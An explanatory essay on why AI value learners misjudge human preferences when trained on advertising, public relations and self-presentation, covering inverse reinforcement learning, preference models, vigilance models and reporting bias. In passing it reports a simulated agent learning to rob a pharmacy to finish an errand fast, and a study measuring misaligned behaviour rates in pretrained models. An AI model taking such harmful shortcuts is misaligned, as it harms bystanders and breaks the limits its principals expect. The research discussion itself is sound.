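# What value learners get wrong when trained on persuasive and aspirational media

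## Value learners and the media they learn from

A value learner is an AI system, or part of one, that infers what people want or value from data about them. Engineers build such systems because nobody has managed to write human values down as rules a machine could follow. The data may be records of what people do, answers to questions, or text and images that people made for other people, including persuasive and aspirational media. Persuasive media, such as advertising and public relations, aim to change what an audience buys, believes or does. Aspirational media show a life, a self or an organisation as someone wishes it to be or to be seen. A value learner that takes either kind at face value may misjudge what people want and act on that mistake.

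### How a system learns values from data

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward, a numerical score, and the system finds by trial and error the behaviour that earns the most of it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour and looks for the reward that the behaviour would maximise. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped originate the method, explained it with the example of a household robot. The robot watches its owner get up, grind some brown things in a noisy machine and add hot water and milk, after which the owner seems happy. It should conclude that people value coffee in the morning.

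One version of the method uses Bayes' rule. The system gives each candidate reward function R a prior probability, P(R), and revises it after observing behaviour D:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

A value learner's conclusions depend heavily on P(D | R), the probability that a person with goals R would behave in the observed way. Russell gave an example in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. Someone takes money from a cash machine, steps back, and does it again. An onlooker is puzzled until they see a camera and realize the person is acting in a film. A learner whose P(D | R) doesn't account for acting would infer that the person has an unusually strong desire for cash.

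Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, applied a related method to language models. Their demonstrations were 4,000 responses that GPT-5.1 had written for adult or child readers. They described every response by eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length, and fitted a small classifier to tell the demonstrations from the trained model's own responses. The reward for a response was the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that it was a demonstration. Training on this reward, after ordinary imitation of the same demonstrations, produced answers that a judge model preferred to the original model's in 85.8% of untied comparisons, against 79.0% for imitation alone. The reward measures how closely a response resembles the demonstrations on those eight features, not what the demonstrator wanted. If the demonstrations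 were sales copy, a response would presumably score well for resembling sales copy.

A preference model learns from comparisons instead. It is a neural network that predicts which of two outputs people will prefer. (Much of the literature says "reward model"; *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes it as a network that maps text to a single reward value.) In an early experiment that Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* recounts, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot attempting a backflip and picked the better attempt. With text, annotators choose between two responses to the same prompt. The usual training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a score r and sets

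P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices. Developers can then train a language model to produce responses that score highly.

Advertisements and profiles can still influence a preference model trained on fresh choices by annotators, because the model normally starts out as a language model that has already gone through pretraining. In pretraining, the first phase of its training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in documents such as news articles, computer code and forum conversations. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* points out that predicting such text accurately involves generating realistic dialogue between people. Although the model isn't given the task of learning values, it learns what people are like, because what a disappointed customer writes next depends on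 what disappointed customers want.

That picture at least partly survives later training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal representations of several model families for the five categories of psychology's moral foundations theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). After pretraining, the models already represented all five as separate directions, and later training changed how those directions were arranged.

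Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that preference models inherit value leanings from the pretrained models they are built on. They gave ten preference models 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked possible one-word answers by score. Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words of individual achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words of attachment, such as "love", higher. The team then trained its own pairs of Llama- and Gemma-based models on identical comparisons. The gap narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant, and it took about 100,000 comparisons or more to bring the two families close together. With a third family, Qwen, 100,000 were not enough. One-word answers show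 only a small part of a model's behaviour, and the study does not trace the leanings to any particular kind of text. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a model trained on human comparisons starts without value leanings.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to establishing a cause by varying the training documents. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and the effect survived later training in weaker form. Because these documents were about AI, the result doesn't directly show how documents about what people want would affect a model, only that the make-up of a corpus can affect its behaviour.

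### Where the idea of learning from stories came from

A few researchers proposed teaching machines human values from media before language models made the practice routine. In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, Russell called books, films and the web an "incredible resource" because they record "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". In an essay for Edge, he wrote that the available data on human action include "most of what has been written, filmed, or observed directly", along with people's attitudes to those actions. He also granted that people are inconsistent and weak-willed. He was more guarded about what machines could learn from reading in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said that novels and other books could give a machine a general prior about human preferences, which it would then refine by dealing with a particular person.

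Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology hypothesized in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) that an AI able to understand stories can learn the values tacitly held by the culture that produced them. They built a system called Quixote on this idea. Georgia Tech's 2016 press release, which has the same title, describes how it works. An earlier program, Scheherazade, gathered many short accounts of one errand from online contributors and worked out which events normally happen and in what order. Quixote turned that structure into a reward signal, so that a simulated agent earned reward for acting as a story's protagonist does. Without this signal, an agent sent to fetch a prescription as fast as possible would learn to rob the pharmacy, whereas with it the agent stands in line and pays.

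Contributors wrote the pharmacy stories for the experiment, not as literature, as VICE's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil* reported, and had no obvious reason to make a trip to the pharmacy look better than it is. *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (Riedl, 2016) makes a much broader argument for the method, treating a society's collected fiction as a substitute for the user manual that humanity lacks, with protagonists who enact the values of their culture. Riedl said in Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016) that a culture's values show "more correctly" in stories than in data at large.

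In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, including Riedl and Harrison, moved to published material. They used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. The strip supplied 1,387 sentences, half for training and half for testing. The language model BERT agreed with the strip's own labels on 61.4% of the test sentences before training on the strip and 90.8% afterwards. Twenty people given the same task agreed with the labels 81.8% of the time. The trained model therefore agreed more closely than people did with a strip meant to show children how they ought to behave. The paper remarks that protagonists often exemplify virtues a society idealises.

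What did this work assume about the record? Chiefly, it seems, that what people put on display is close to what they value, and that volume takes care of the rest. Riedl was uneasy about anyone selecting the stories and told VICE that with more examples it becomes easier to find the "average behavior". A little notation helps to see where that holds. Let v be what people want on some scale, and let document i display

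dᵢ = v + b + eᵢ

where eᵢ is an error peculiar to the document and b is an error that all the documents share. As the number of documents grows, the eᵢ cancel and the average approaches v + b. More data therefore deals with eccentric authors and does nothing about a slant they have in common. Riedl had already seen one such slant. Stories worth telling are outliers, he warned, so a system that read only news of bank robberies would never learn what most robberies have in common. A novelist, though, has reasons to show weakness, boredom and bad faith. Someone selling gym memberships has few.

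Developers still train models on stories, but for a different purpose. The older proposal was to learn values from stories. In experiments described on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic instead chooses the values first and has fictional stories written to fit them. It trains models on these stories, and on documents that imitate pretraining data, to set out the values at length.

### Advertising, public relations and self-presentation

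*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that appeals to a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist, and it includes advertisements as an example. The paper adds that some pretraining text is meant to persuade and that models could learn to mimic its style. Audits of training corpora would be needed to measure how much of this text there is. It comes from three sources, which should be considered separately because different people choose the content for different reasons.

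In advertising, a seller pays for a message and decides what goes into it, often through an agency, to get people to buy something. The people shown are usually performers, and the desires shown are the seller's guess about the audience. That guess is some evidence of what people want, since a firm that misjudges its customers loses money. But it is a guess about what will get people to buy, which may differ from what they are glad to have bought.

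Organisational public relations covers press releases, annual statements and the "our values" page of a company's website. Staff write these and managers approve them to shape the organisation's reputation with journalists, investors, regulators and possible recruits. Such text often looks like news or plain information, so a learner may find it harder to recognise than an advertisement. It is also unclear whose preferences it could reflect, because an organisation's statement need not match what anyone who works there wants.

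Self-presentation means choosing what to reveal about oneself based on how others, such as friends, employers or possible partners, might judge it. A profile can mix sincere description with flattery, and its author may not know exactly how much of each it contains.

### What a learner might recover

Suppose a gym advertises with a photograph of a lean, smiling woman on a treadmill at sunrise. One member's online profile reads "gym before work, five days a week". According to the gym's entrance log, that member came eleven times in January and twice in March, always in the evening.

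The photograph and the profile both show fitness, discipline and early rising. These are displayed values, meaning the values a text or image shows, whoever holds them. The member's actual preferences are what the member wants in practice, which can be estimated from choices, records and private reports. The log is the best single piece of evidence here, but it is inconclusive. The two visits in March could result from a loss of interest, a new shift at work or a bad knee, and asking the member confidentially might show which. Ideal preferences are what the member wishes to want, or would want on reflection. The member may sincerely wish to be a person who trains at dawn, or may only want to impress a colleague. If the wish is sincere, the profile is a fair guide to the member's ideal preferences, though a poor guide to conduct.

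An assistant that planned the member's week from the profile would book five early classes. One that worked from the log might suggest cancelling the membership. Which would serve the member better is a separate question. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes revealed preferences from ideal preferences, and both from interests and values. He argues that no amount of human-generated data can settle the question by itself, because people could be mistaken in what they do and in what they believe.

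People's choices can conflict with the reasons they give, even without an audience to impress. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) used a survey of 1,376 people on energy policy in a Dutch municipality. Participants divided 100 points among six policy options and could explain each allocation in writing, which 876 did at least once. Someone might back a policy associated with sustainability but write only about saving money. The team compared methods of estimating values from the points, the explanations, or both. Methods that explicitly handled such conflicts by prioritizing the written reasons agreed better with human evaluators. Agreement with evaluators is a sensible measure for a consultation, but it doesn't show whether the reasons or the points would have better predicted what participants later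 did at home.

### The four links

The worry that value learners go wrong on persuasive and aspirational media is a chain of separate claims:

1. *The media depart from actual preferences.* Testing this takes a comparison of advertisements, corporate statements or profiles with private reports or records of conduct, as with the profile and the entrance log.
2. *Training corpora contain much of such media.* A severe distortion in a sliver of the data might have little effect, so somebody has to count.
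3. *Learners take over the distortion.* This need not follow from the first two. A learner might show vigilance, that is, adjust how far it believes a source for the source's intentions and incentives, much as an adult reader discounts a gym's photograph.
4. *Corrections reduce the distortion.* Developers might filter the material out, label it by source, or add anchor data, a smaller body of data with little motive to persuade, such as the log.

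Evidence for one link is easy to mistake for evidence for the next. A large gap between profiles and attendance, for instance, is a fact about people, and would be just as large if every model discounted profiles perfectly. Christian and colleagues and Tice and colleagues found that pretraining affects models' values and behaviour, but this supports only part of the third link because neither team isolated the effect of text written to sell or impress.

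## What can be inferred from a speaker who wants to persuade

The third link concerns whether learners have to adopt a distortion or could see through it. That depends partly on how much a careful learner could infer from persuasive media in principle. Theory can help answer this without data on real advertisements, but it can't establish how large the distortion is in practice.

### An invented car market

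Suppose that 30% of car buyers care most about adventure and 70% care most about running costs. Car advertisements show adventure 75% of the time and running costs the rest. Private accounts, such as messages to a friend about which car to get, dwell on adventure 30% of the time, in line with the buyers themselves. A value learner has a corpus of 80% advertisements and 20% private accounts, without labels. If it simply counts themes, it estimates the share of adventure-minded buyers as

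0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.66

That is 66%, more than twice the true figure. A larger corpus only narrows the interval around 66%. The usual 95% interval for sampling error runs from about 63% to 69% with 1,000 documents, and from 65.9% to 66.1% with a million.

Odds describe the distortion more conveniently than percentage points. The odds of adventure among buyers are 30 to 70, or 3/7. In advertisements they are 75 to 25, or 3, which is seven times as high. If p is the true share of adventure-minded buyers, q the share of advertisements that show adventure, and m the multiplier, then

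q / (1 − q) = m × p / (1 − p)

Suppose an agency has 100 true customer stories, 30 about adventure and 70 about running costs. If the multiplier is seven, the agency is seven times as likely to use any given adventure story as any given story about costs. The adventure stories then carry 75% of the total weight (210 against 70), even though every story is true. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues model this kind of selective truth-telling, using the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not.

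A learner that knew the multiplier was 7 could divide it out and arrive at 30%. Advertisements alone don't reveal the multiplier, however, as a few combinations show:

| Buyers who care most about adventure | Multiplier | Advertisements showing adventure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 75% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 75% | 1 | 75% |
| 90% | 1/3 | 75% |

Every row gives the same probability to any collection of advertisements, so by Bayes' rule, seeing the data doesn't change how plausible the rows are relative to one another. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. More advertisements would let the learner estimate the 75% very precisely, but would not help it distinguish "30% and multiplier 7" from "75% and multiplier 1".

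The learner's conclusions about buyers therefore depend on its assumptions about advertisers. If it assumes a multiplier between 3 and 10, it can place the share of adventure-minded buyers between 23% and 50%, a wide range that still excludes 75%. Taking advertisements at face value is also an assumption, that the multiplier is 1. The reasoning behind anchor data is that the private accounts would settle the question if the learner could identify them and had grounds to think their own multiplier was close to 1.

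### Goals and methods

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine a learner that already knows a person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, and tries to infer the person's reward function, or goals. In their model, a planner turns the goals into actions and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes.

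Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The short proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Since the learner already knows everything the person would do, further observation can't rule out any set of goals.

A learner that prefers simple explanations can still settle on an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find that several absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. In another, the person wants exactly what they do and is perfect at achieving it. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length that reverses both the goals and how the person pursues them, so that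 the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

The paper doesn't prove every step. It argues mostly qualitatively that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because the sensible one would have to specify how strong each bias is, in whom and in which situations. Measured length also depends on the programming language chosen. But it seems hard to avoid the conclusion that a learner needs what the paper calls normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that it can't get them from observation alone. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally.

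In the car market, the multiplier corresponds to the planner. A preference for simplicity would even favour the wrong row of the table, because "buyers want what advertisements show" needs no multiplier. Advertisements also add a difficulty, because Armstrong and Mindermann's learner observes the person whose goals it is inferring, while a learner trained on advertisements observes the seller and must infer the buyers' goals from what the seller seems to believe about them.

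The task may still be possible, because the theorem concerns a learner that assumes nothing about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few minimal assumptions, with enough data, would be enough. One such assumption is that private accounts are undistorted.

### The rational model of vigilance

For advertisements, the useful assumptions would be about why a seller says one thing and not another. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in ordinary listeners. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have cognitive mechanisms that protect them against misinformation, whether accidental or deliberate. In *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) developed a mathematical model of the part of this vigilance that concerns a speaker's motives. They built on the Rational Speech Acts framework,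 in which speakers choose their words by predicting how listeners will interpret them, and listeners interpret the words by reasoning about that choice. Earlier versions of the framework mostly assumed that the speaker wants to help.

Suppose someone is considering a credit card that a friend recommends. Let *a* stand for an action open to the listener, such as signing up, and A for the set of all such actions. R_L(a) is the reward the listener gets from the action. R_S(a) is the reward the speaker gets if the listener takes it, such as a referral bonus. The speaker values the action at

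R_joint(a) = λ R_L(a) + (1 − λ) R_S(a)

where λ, the speaker's benevolence, lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the speaker considers only the listener's reward, and at λ = 0 only their own.

The speaker then chooses an utterance *u*, expecting a naive listener who takes words at face value. Write π(a | u) for the probability that this naive listener takes action *a* after hearing *u*. The probability that the speaker says *u* is

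P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ, A) ∝ exp{ β Σₐ R_joint(a) π(a | u) }

The sum over all actions in A is the joint reward the speaker can expect from saying *u*. The parameter β measures how consistently the speaker picks the best utterance. At 0 the speaker chooses at random, and at high values the speaker nearly always picks the best one. The sign ∝ means the probabilities of all possible utterances still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

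A vigilant listener works backwards from the utterance:

P_L(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ, A) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

The last three terms are the listener's prior beliefs about the speaker's reward, the listener's own reward, and the speaker's benevolence. A listener who is unsure about the speaker's reward or benevolence sums the result over the possibilities.

Suppose the card is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the listener, and refusing it is worth 0. The friend can recommend the card or warn against it, and gets a bonus worth 1 if the listener signs up. The naive listener always follows the advice, and β is 2. If the friend is wholly selfish (λ = 0), a recommendation leaves the probability that the card is good at 50%, because the friend would have recommended a bad card just as readily. The probability rises to 64% with λ = 0.5 and to 88% with λ = 1. Without the bonus, a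 recommendation from the friend with λ = 0.5 would raise it to 73% instead of 64%. The bonus is another possible reason for the recommendation, which makes the recommendation weaker evidence that the card is good. This effect is known as explaining away.

People seem to reason roughly this way. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports an experiment in which 626 American adults judged recommendations of credit cards, houses and medicines. The researchers varied who gave the advice (for the credit card, a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner) and how much that person stood to gain. Across the 16 combinations in each setting, average judgements correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. But a crude rule that subtracts the adviser's incentive from their benevolence explained just as much of the variation in individual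 answers, about 32%, so the high correlations are weaker evidence for the model than they appear.

A second experiment, with 555 people, told the two accounts apart by making speaker and listener gain together. The friend and the new cardholder split the referral bonus, for instance. Larger incentives now increased trust, as the model predicted and the subtraction rule did not. A speaker with something to gain isn't automatically unreliable, then. It depends on how the gain is related to whatever the listener wants to know. (Researchers have since used the same equations as a yardstick for language models, beginning with Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*)

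### When the unknown is what buyers want

The person offered a credit card is trying to find out whether the card is any good, while a value learner trained on a car advertisement is meant to infer what the audience wants. The learner is also more like someone overhearing the sales pitch than a member of that audience. Oktar and colleagues' model doesn't cover this situation, but the necessary changes are fairly clear.

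The utterance *u* becomes the advertisement's theme, and the unknown becomes p, the share of buyers who care most about adventure. Let G(u, p) be the profit the seller expects from showing theme *u* to such an audience. The seller's choice and the learner's inference are then

P_S(u | p) ∝ exp{ β G(u, p) }

P(p | u) ∝ P_S(u | p) × P(p)

A wholly selfish car seller's choice of theme may reveal a good deal about buyers, because selfishness gives the seller a reason to find out what moves them. The seller's praise is still no evidence that the car is good. A benevolent speaker can be a worse guide to what the audience wants. A road-safety charity, for example, shows people driving slowly because it thinks they should, though many of the drivers it addresses may want to drive fast.

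A learner that simply marked down every selfish source would therefore be applying a rule made for judging products. To judge buyers it needs to know G, that is, how profit depends on the theme and the audience. With only two themes, the odds that the seller shows adventure are

exp{ β [G(adventure, p) − G(running costs, p)] }

and the multiplier of 7 stands for everything in this expression apart from the buyers' own odds. It could include a higher profit margin on off-road models, an agency's mistaken beliefs, or the fact that mountains photograph better than fuel receipts.

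*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models listeners who expect a persuader to present the strongest evidence available, and who therefore count a weak argument against the persuader's case. In an experiment using a simple game called the Stick Contest, this model accounted for people's judgements better than rival models did. If a car advertisement never mentions fuel, a shopper might reasonably suspect that the car uses a lot of it, while a value learner might conclude that buyers don't care about fuel. Either explanation could account for the silence by itself, so the learner has to know something about the car before it can learn much about the buyers.

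The learner also has to know how buyers respond to persuasion, since the seller chooses a theme with that response in mind. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives several formulas for how real audiences systematically depart from Bayes' rule. One of them, Grether's α–β model, raises the prior probability to one power and the weight of the new evidence to another. When both powers are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, and a power above 1 on the evidence describes someone who reads too much into it. If an appeal works because buyers read too much into a photograph, its success is evidence of that habit as well as of what they want. Each power is another unknown that, like the multiplier, can't be inferred from advertisements alone.

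### Do surviving sellers know what buyers want?

The best argument for using advertisements as evidence of what people want is that competition removes firms that keep misjudging their customers. Those that survive have learned, by insight or by trial and error, what moves buyers. A corpus of advertisements would then summarise an enormous number of experiments on human wants, run by people who lose money when they are wrong and so have much more at stake than someone answering a survey.

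For this to work, sellers have to know which advertisements sell. Hartnett, Kennedy and colleagues asked marketers around the world to predict which television advertisements were more effective (*Marketers' intuitions about the sales effectiveness of advertisements*, 2016). Their predictions were no more accurate than chance, although people with experience of the product category did slightly better. The problem extends beyond a few poor judges. In a 2017 talk, *How's Your Judgement?*, Hartnett and Kennedy described a survey in which about 700 decision-makers at a global consumer-goods company and its agencies made about 2,200 such predictions.

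If firms dropped the advertisements that failed and kept those that worked, good ones would accumulate even if nobody knew why they worked. But sales rise and fall for many reasons, and a single campaign's effect is usually small and hard to measure. Such weak feedback probably eliminates disastrous campaigns, but it is less likely to match the mix of themes to what buyers want.

*What's Advertising Content Worth?* (Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues, 2010) reports a field experiment with a South African consumer lender that had operated for more than twenty years and was among the country's largest and most profitable. The lender sent loan offers to 53,194 former clients, randomly varying the interest rate and eight features of the letter. It was particularly confident in a line saying that staff spoke the client's language, and insisted that most eligible clients receive it. The line's estimated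 effect on applications was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The experiment could detect only fairly large effects of any single feature, so a small benefit remains possible. The researchers' own predictions, based on laboratory psychology, also had only modest success.

Some features did work. On average, 8.5% of clients applied, and showing a photograph of a woman instead of a man raised that figure by 0.57 percentage points. Lowering the monthly interest rate by two points, a cut of roughly a quarter, had about the same effect. With so many features under test, about one would look effective by chance, and Bertrand and colleagues advise some caution about individual results. If the lender had noticed the effect and put a woman on every letter, a learner that read the letters as a record of what borrowers value would have a hard time explaining the photograph,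 which wasn't part of the loan. The photograph probably told clients little about the loan either, since they had all borrowed from the firm before and knew the product.

Bertrand and colleagues suggest that persuasion can change the utility that drives a decision without changing the utility a person later experiences. So even a seller who knows exactly what persuades people may know only what influences their choices.

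The photograph's effect was also small. It increased applications by 0.57 percentage points, or about six per thousand letters, and more than nine in ten recipients didn't apply whichever picture they got. An appeal can be well worth using because it sways people who are close to changing their minds, even if it has little effect on most people's choices.

The same thing could happen in the car market. Suppose an adventure advertisement wins over 2% of adventure-minded buyers and nobody else, which is 0.6% of all buyers (0.02 × 0.30). An advertisement about running costs wins over only 0.5% of cost-minded buyers, because most of them have already compared the figures, and so gains 0.35% of all buyers (0.005 × 0.70). Sellers who knew this would show adventure every time. Even with competition working perfectly, 100% of advertisements would then show adventure, which is further from the true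 share of adventure-minded buyers (30%) than the original 75%.

Sellers also stress what sets their product apart. If all small cars cost about the same to run, no manufacturer gains much by advertising low running costs, even if those costs are why people buy small cars. Few advertisements mention working brakes, though nearly everyone wants them, because every car already has them. When advertisements leave out a theme, buyers may not care about it, or they may care so much that every seller already provides it.

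The market-selection argument still supports the weaker conclusion that a theme many firms keep paying for over many years probably appeals to somebody. Comparing two countries may also be safer than estimating the odds among buyers in either one. If the multiplier is the same in both, it cancels out when the learner divides the advertising odds in one by those in the other. For example, if advertisements in a second country show adventure at odds of 1 (half the time), compared with 3 in the first, the learner can infer that the odds among buyers there are a third of those in the first country, without knowing the odds among buyers in either. This assumes that sellers in both countries distort to the same degree, and differences in products, rivals or advertising rules could easily make that false.

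### Reporting bias

The private accounts have so far served as an honest benchmark because their writers weren't trying to persuade anyone. But such writers still choose what to record, and they mostly record the notable and leave out the ordinary. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), call the resulting gap between the world and its description in text "reporting bias".

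In about a trillion words of web text, the phrase "was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. "Murdered" was about seven times as common as "blinked". Writers mentioned a person's head roughly 400 times as often as a person's spleen, although people generally have both. "Won the race" was more than six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

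Their figures for transport accidents give a rough odds multiplier. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 aeroplane crashes in 2006, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. The odds of a crash being a plane crash rather than a motorcycle crash were therefore about 2,700 times as high in the text as in the accident figures. Phrase counts are a crude measure, since thousands of pages can discuss one crash and the text wasn't limited to American crashes in 2006. Still, the distortion is very large, even though most of the writers were presumably not trying to sell anything.

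Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the pattern. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more, so they don't state what the listener can take for granted. People also prefer to talk about what interests them. A new owner is more likely to write about driving over a mountain pass than about the car using as much petrol as expected, even if fuel economy was the reason for buying it.

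Vigilance offers little protection here, because the owner is sincere when writing to a friend, and the model of Oktar and colleagues would give the owner a λ close to 1. But if reporting bias doubled the odds of adventure in private accounts, adventure would make up 46% of them instead of 30%. A learner that treated these accounts as undistorted would estimate the advertisers' multiplier at 3.5, half its true value, and would overestimate the share of adventure-minded buyers by 16 percentage points.

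What people choose to mention is some evidence of what they value. Gordon and Van Durme observe that the more people care about something, the more likely they are to report it even when it is unsurprising. For example, reports of a forest fire give the number of homes lost but seldom the number of chipmunks killed. But importance, rarity and entertainment value all raise the number of mentions, so a value learner can't separate them by counting mentions alone.

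Some sentences reveal what the speaker takes for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for such sentences, but warn that they know of no complete solution. The same approach might work for preferences. Someone who writes "lovely car, but it drinks petrol" reveals a concern with running costs that a satisfied owner would have no reason to mention.

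Collecting more text of the same sort doesn't seem to help, judging from research on images. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied the captions used to train vision-language models. People caption a photo "at the game today!" rather than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field". The team estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images, described where things were in relation to one another. The models they tested did poorly on such relations, on counting, on negation and on what happens before and after an event. Larger models, more captions and captions translated from other languages did not by themselves remove the weakness. These are reasoning skills rather than preferences, but the explanation would apply to both, because people's habits of leaving things out are the same however large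 the corpus is.

When annotators described the same photographs under instructions written for newer datasets, they mentioned numbers and positions two to three times as often as under an older dataset's instructions. Kamath and colleagues also wrote their own instructions, which led annotators to include negation and the order of events as well, and training on the resulting captions improved a model's performance. The equivalent for the car market would be to ask buyers directly how much running costs mattered to them, instead of gathering more of what they volunteer.

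## Advertisements compared with the values people report

Since the 1980s, marketing scholars have counted the values that advertisements display, and a few have compared the counts with surveys of the public. These comparisons test the first link, that persuasive media depart from actual preferences. They test it indirectly, because most of the surveys record what people say they value, not what they choose.

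Studies that count the values in advertisements are much more common than studies that compare them with the values the public holds. *Evolution in the usage of localised appeals* (2008) sorts research on the values in advertising into studies of change over time, studies of differences between countries, and studies that compare advertisements with the public's values. For the last group it cites only work by Richard Pollay, a marketing professor at the University of British Columbia, and his co-author Katherine Gallagher.

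### How researchers count values

In a content analysis of advertisements, researchers collect a sample, define a list of values, and ask coders to record which values each advertisement displays. For *Modernization and Tradition in an Age of Globalization* (2004), Zhang and Harwood recorded 84 hours of evening television on a national, a provincial and a city channel in China during two weeks of summer 2000. The recordings contained 664 commercials. Zhang and two graduate students watched 168 of them and agreed through discussion on 13 value themes. Two coders then assigned each of the remaining 496 commercials to the theme that seemed dominant. The most common theme was the product's quality or effectiveness (26%), followed by family (12%), modernity (11%), and beauty/youth and pleasure (9% each).

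Such a result depends partly on how researchers choose their sample. Zhang and Harwood kept repeated commercials because viewers see them repeatedly. Other researchers remove repeats, and so measure what advertisers made instead of what audiences saw. Developers face the same choice when they decide whether to delete duplicate pages from a training corpus. The mix of products also affects the result. An earlier study that Zhang and Harwood cite found the value of youth in 75% of American clothing commercials. If youth appeared in 10% of all other commercials, and clothing commercials grew from 10% to 20% of the sample, the overall share showing youth would rise from 16.5% to 23%, even if the values of sellers and viewers stayed the same.

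Most later researchers took all or much of their list of values from Pollay's *Measuring the Cultural Values Manifest in Advertising* (1983). Other scholars had counted the kinds of people that advertisements show, but Pollay thought this left out whether the advertisements encouraged safety or adventure, or affiliation or independence. He drew on earlier work, including Milton Rokeach's research on human values, and defined 42 appeals that could occur in any medium, such as family, status, safety, durable, modern and "dear" (expensive). Zhang and Harwood wrote a shorter list because long ones included categories, such as adventure, that hardly ever occurred in Chinese commercials.

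Two coders will agree on many advertisements by luck alone, so researchers usually report a corrected figure such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of advertisements on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two coders each mark "adventure" on a random 5% of advertisements, they agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), nearly always because neither marked the advertisement, and their kappa is 0. Zhang and Harwood's coders also agreed on 90% of the 240 commercials that both of them coded. But they had many themes to choose from, so they would have agreed by chance far less often, and they scored 0.87 on Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa.

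A high score means that the coders applied the definitions the same way, but viewers may still have noticed something else. A count also doesn't show how much each appeal matters within an advertisement. For example, a car advertisement might show a mountain road across two pages and print the fuel consumption in a corner. A coder who records every appeal would give adventure and economy one mark each, while a coder who records only the dominant theme would give adventure one mark and economy none. Neither result is a good measure of what the seller was emphasising, or by how much.

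### The distorted mirror

Pollay argues in *The Distorted Mirror* (1986) that advertisers select from a society's values the ones they believe will sell best. People do hold these values, but the selection gives a false picture of the society's values as a whole. He based the article on a review of what scholars in the humanities and social sciences had written about advertising, so his evidence is informed opinion rather than measurements.

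Morris Holbrook, another marketing scholar, criticised the thesis in 1987, and Pollay answered the same year. In *Reklamlarda Değerler*, an analysis of Turkish television advertising, Onay paraphrases Pollay's reasons for expecting distortion. Some values attach more easily to the products on sale, some are easier to show in a picture or a short drama, and some are more likely to be believed or to provoke a strong response. People who work in advertising and marketing also have their own professional subculture, whose values may differ from the public's.

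Most of these reasons describe what a seller gains by choosing one theme over another, and in the previous section's car market they would all go into the multiplier. The professional subculture is different because it could distort advertisements even if nobody profited from the distortion. *Documenting the changing cultural values in TV advertising in Ireland* (O'Driscoll, 2021) cites research suggesting that the identities and opinions of advertising's creative staff influence campaigns.

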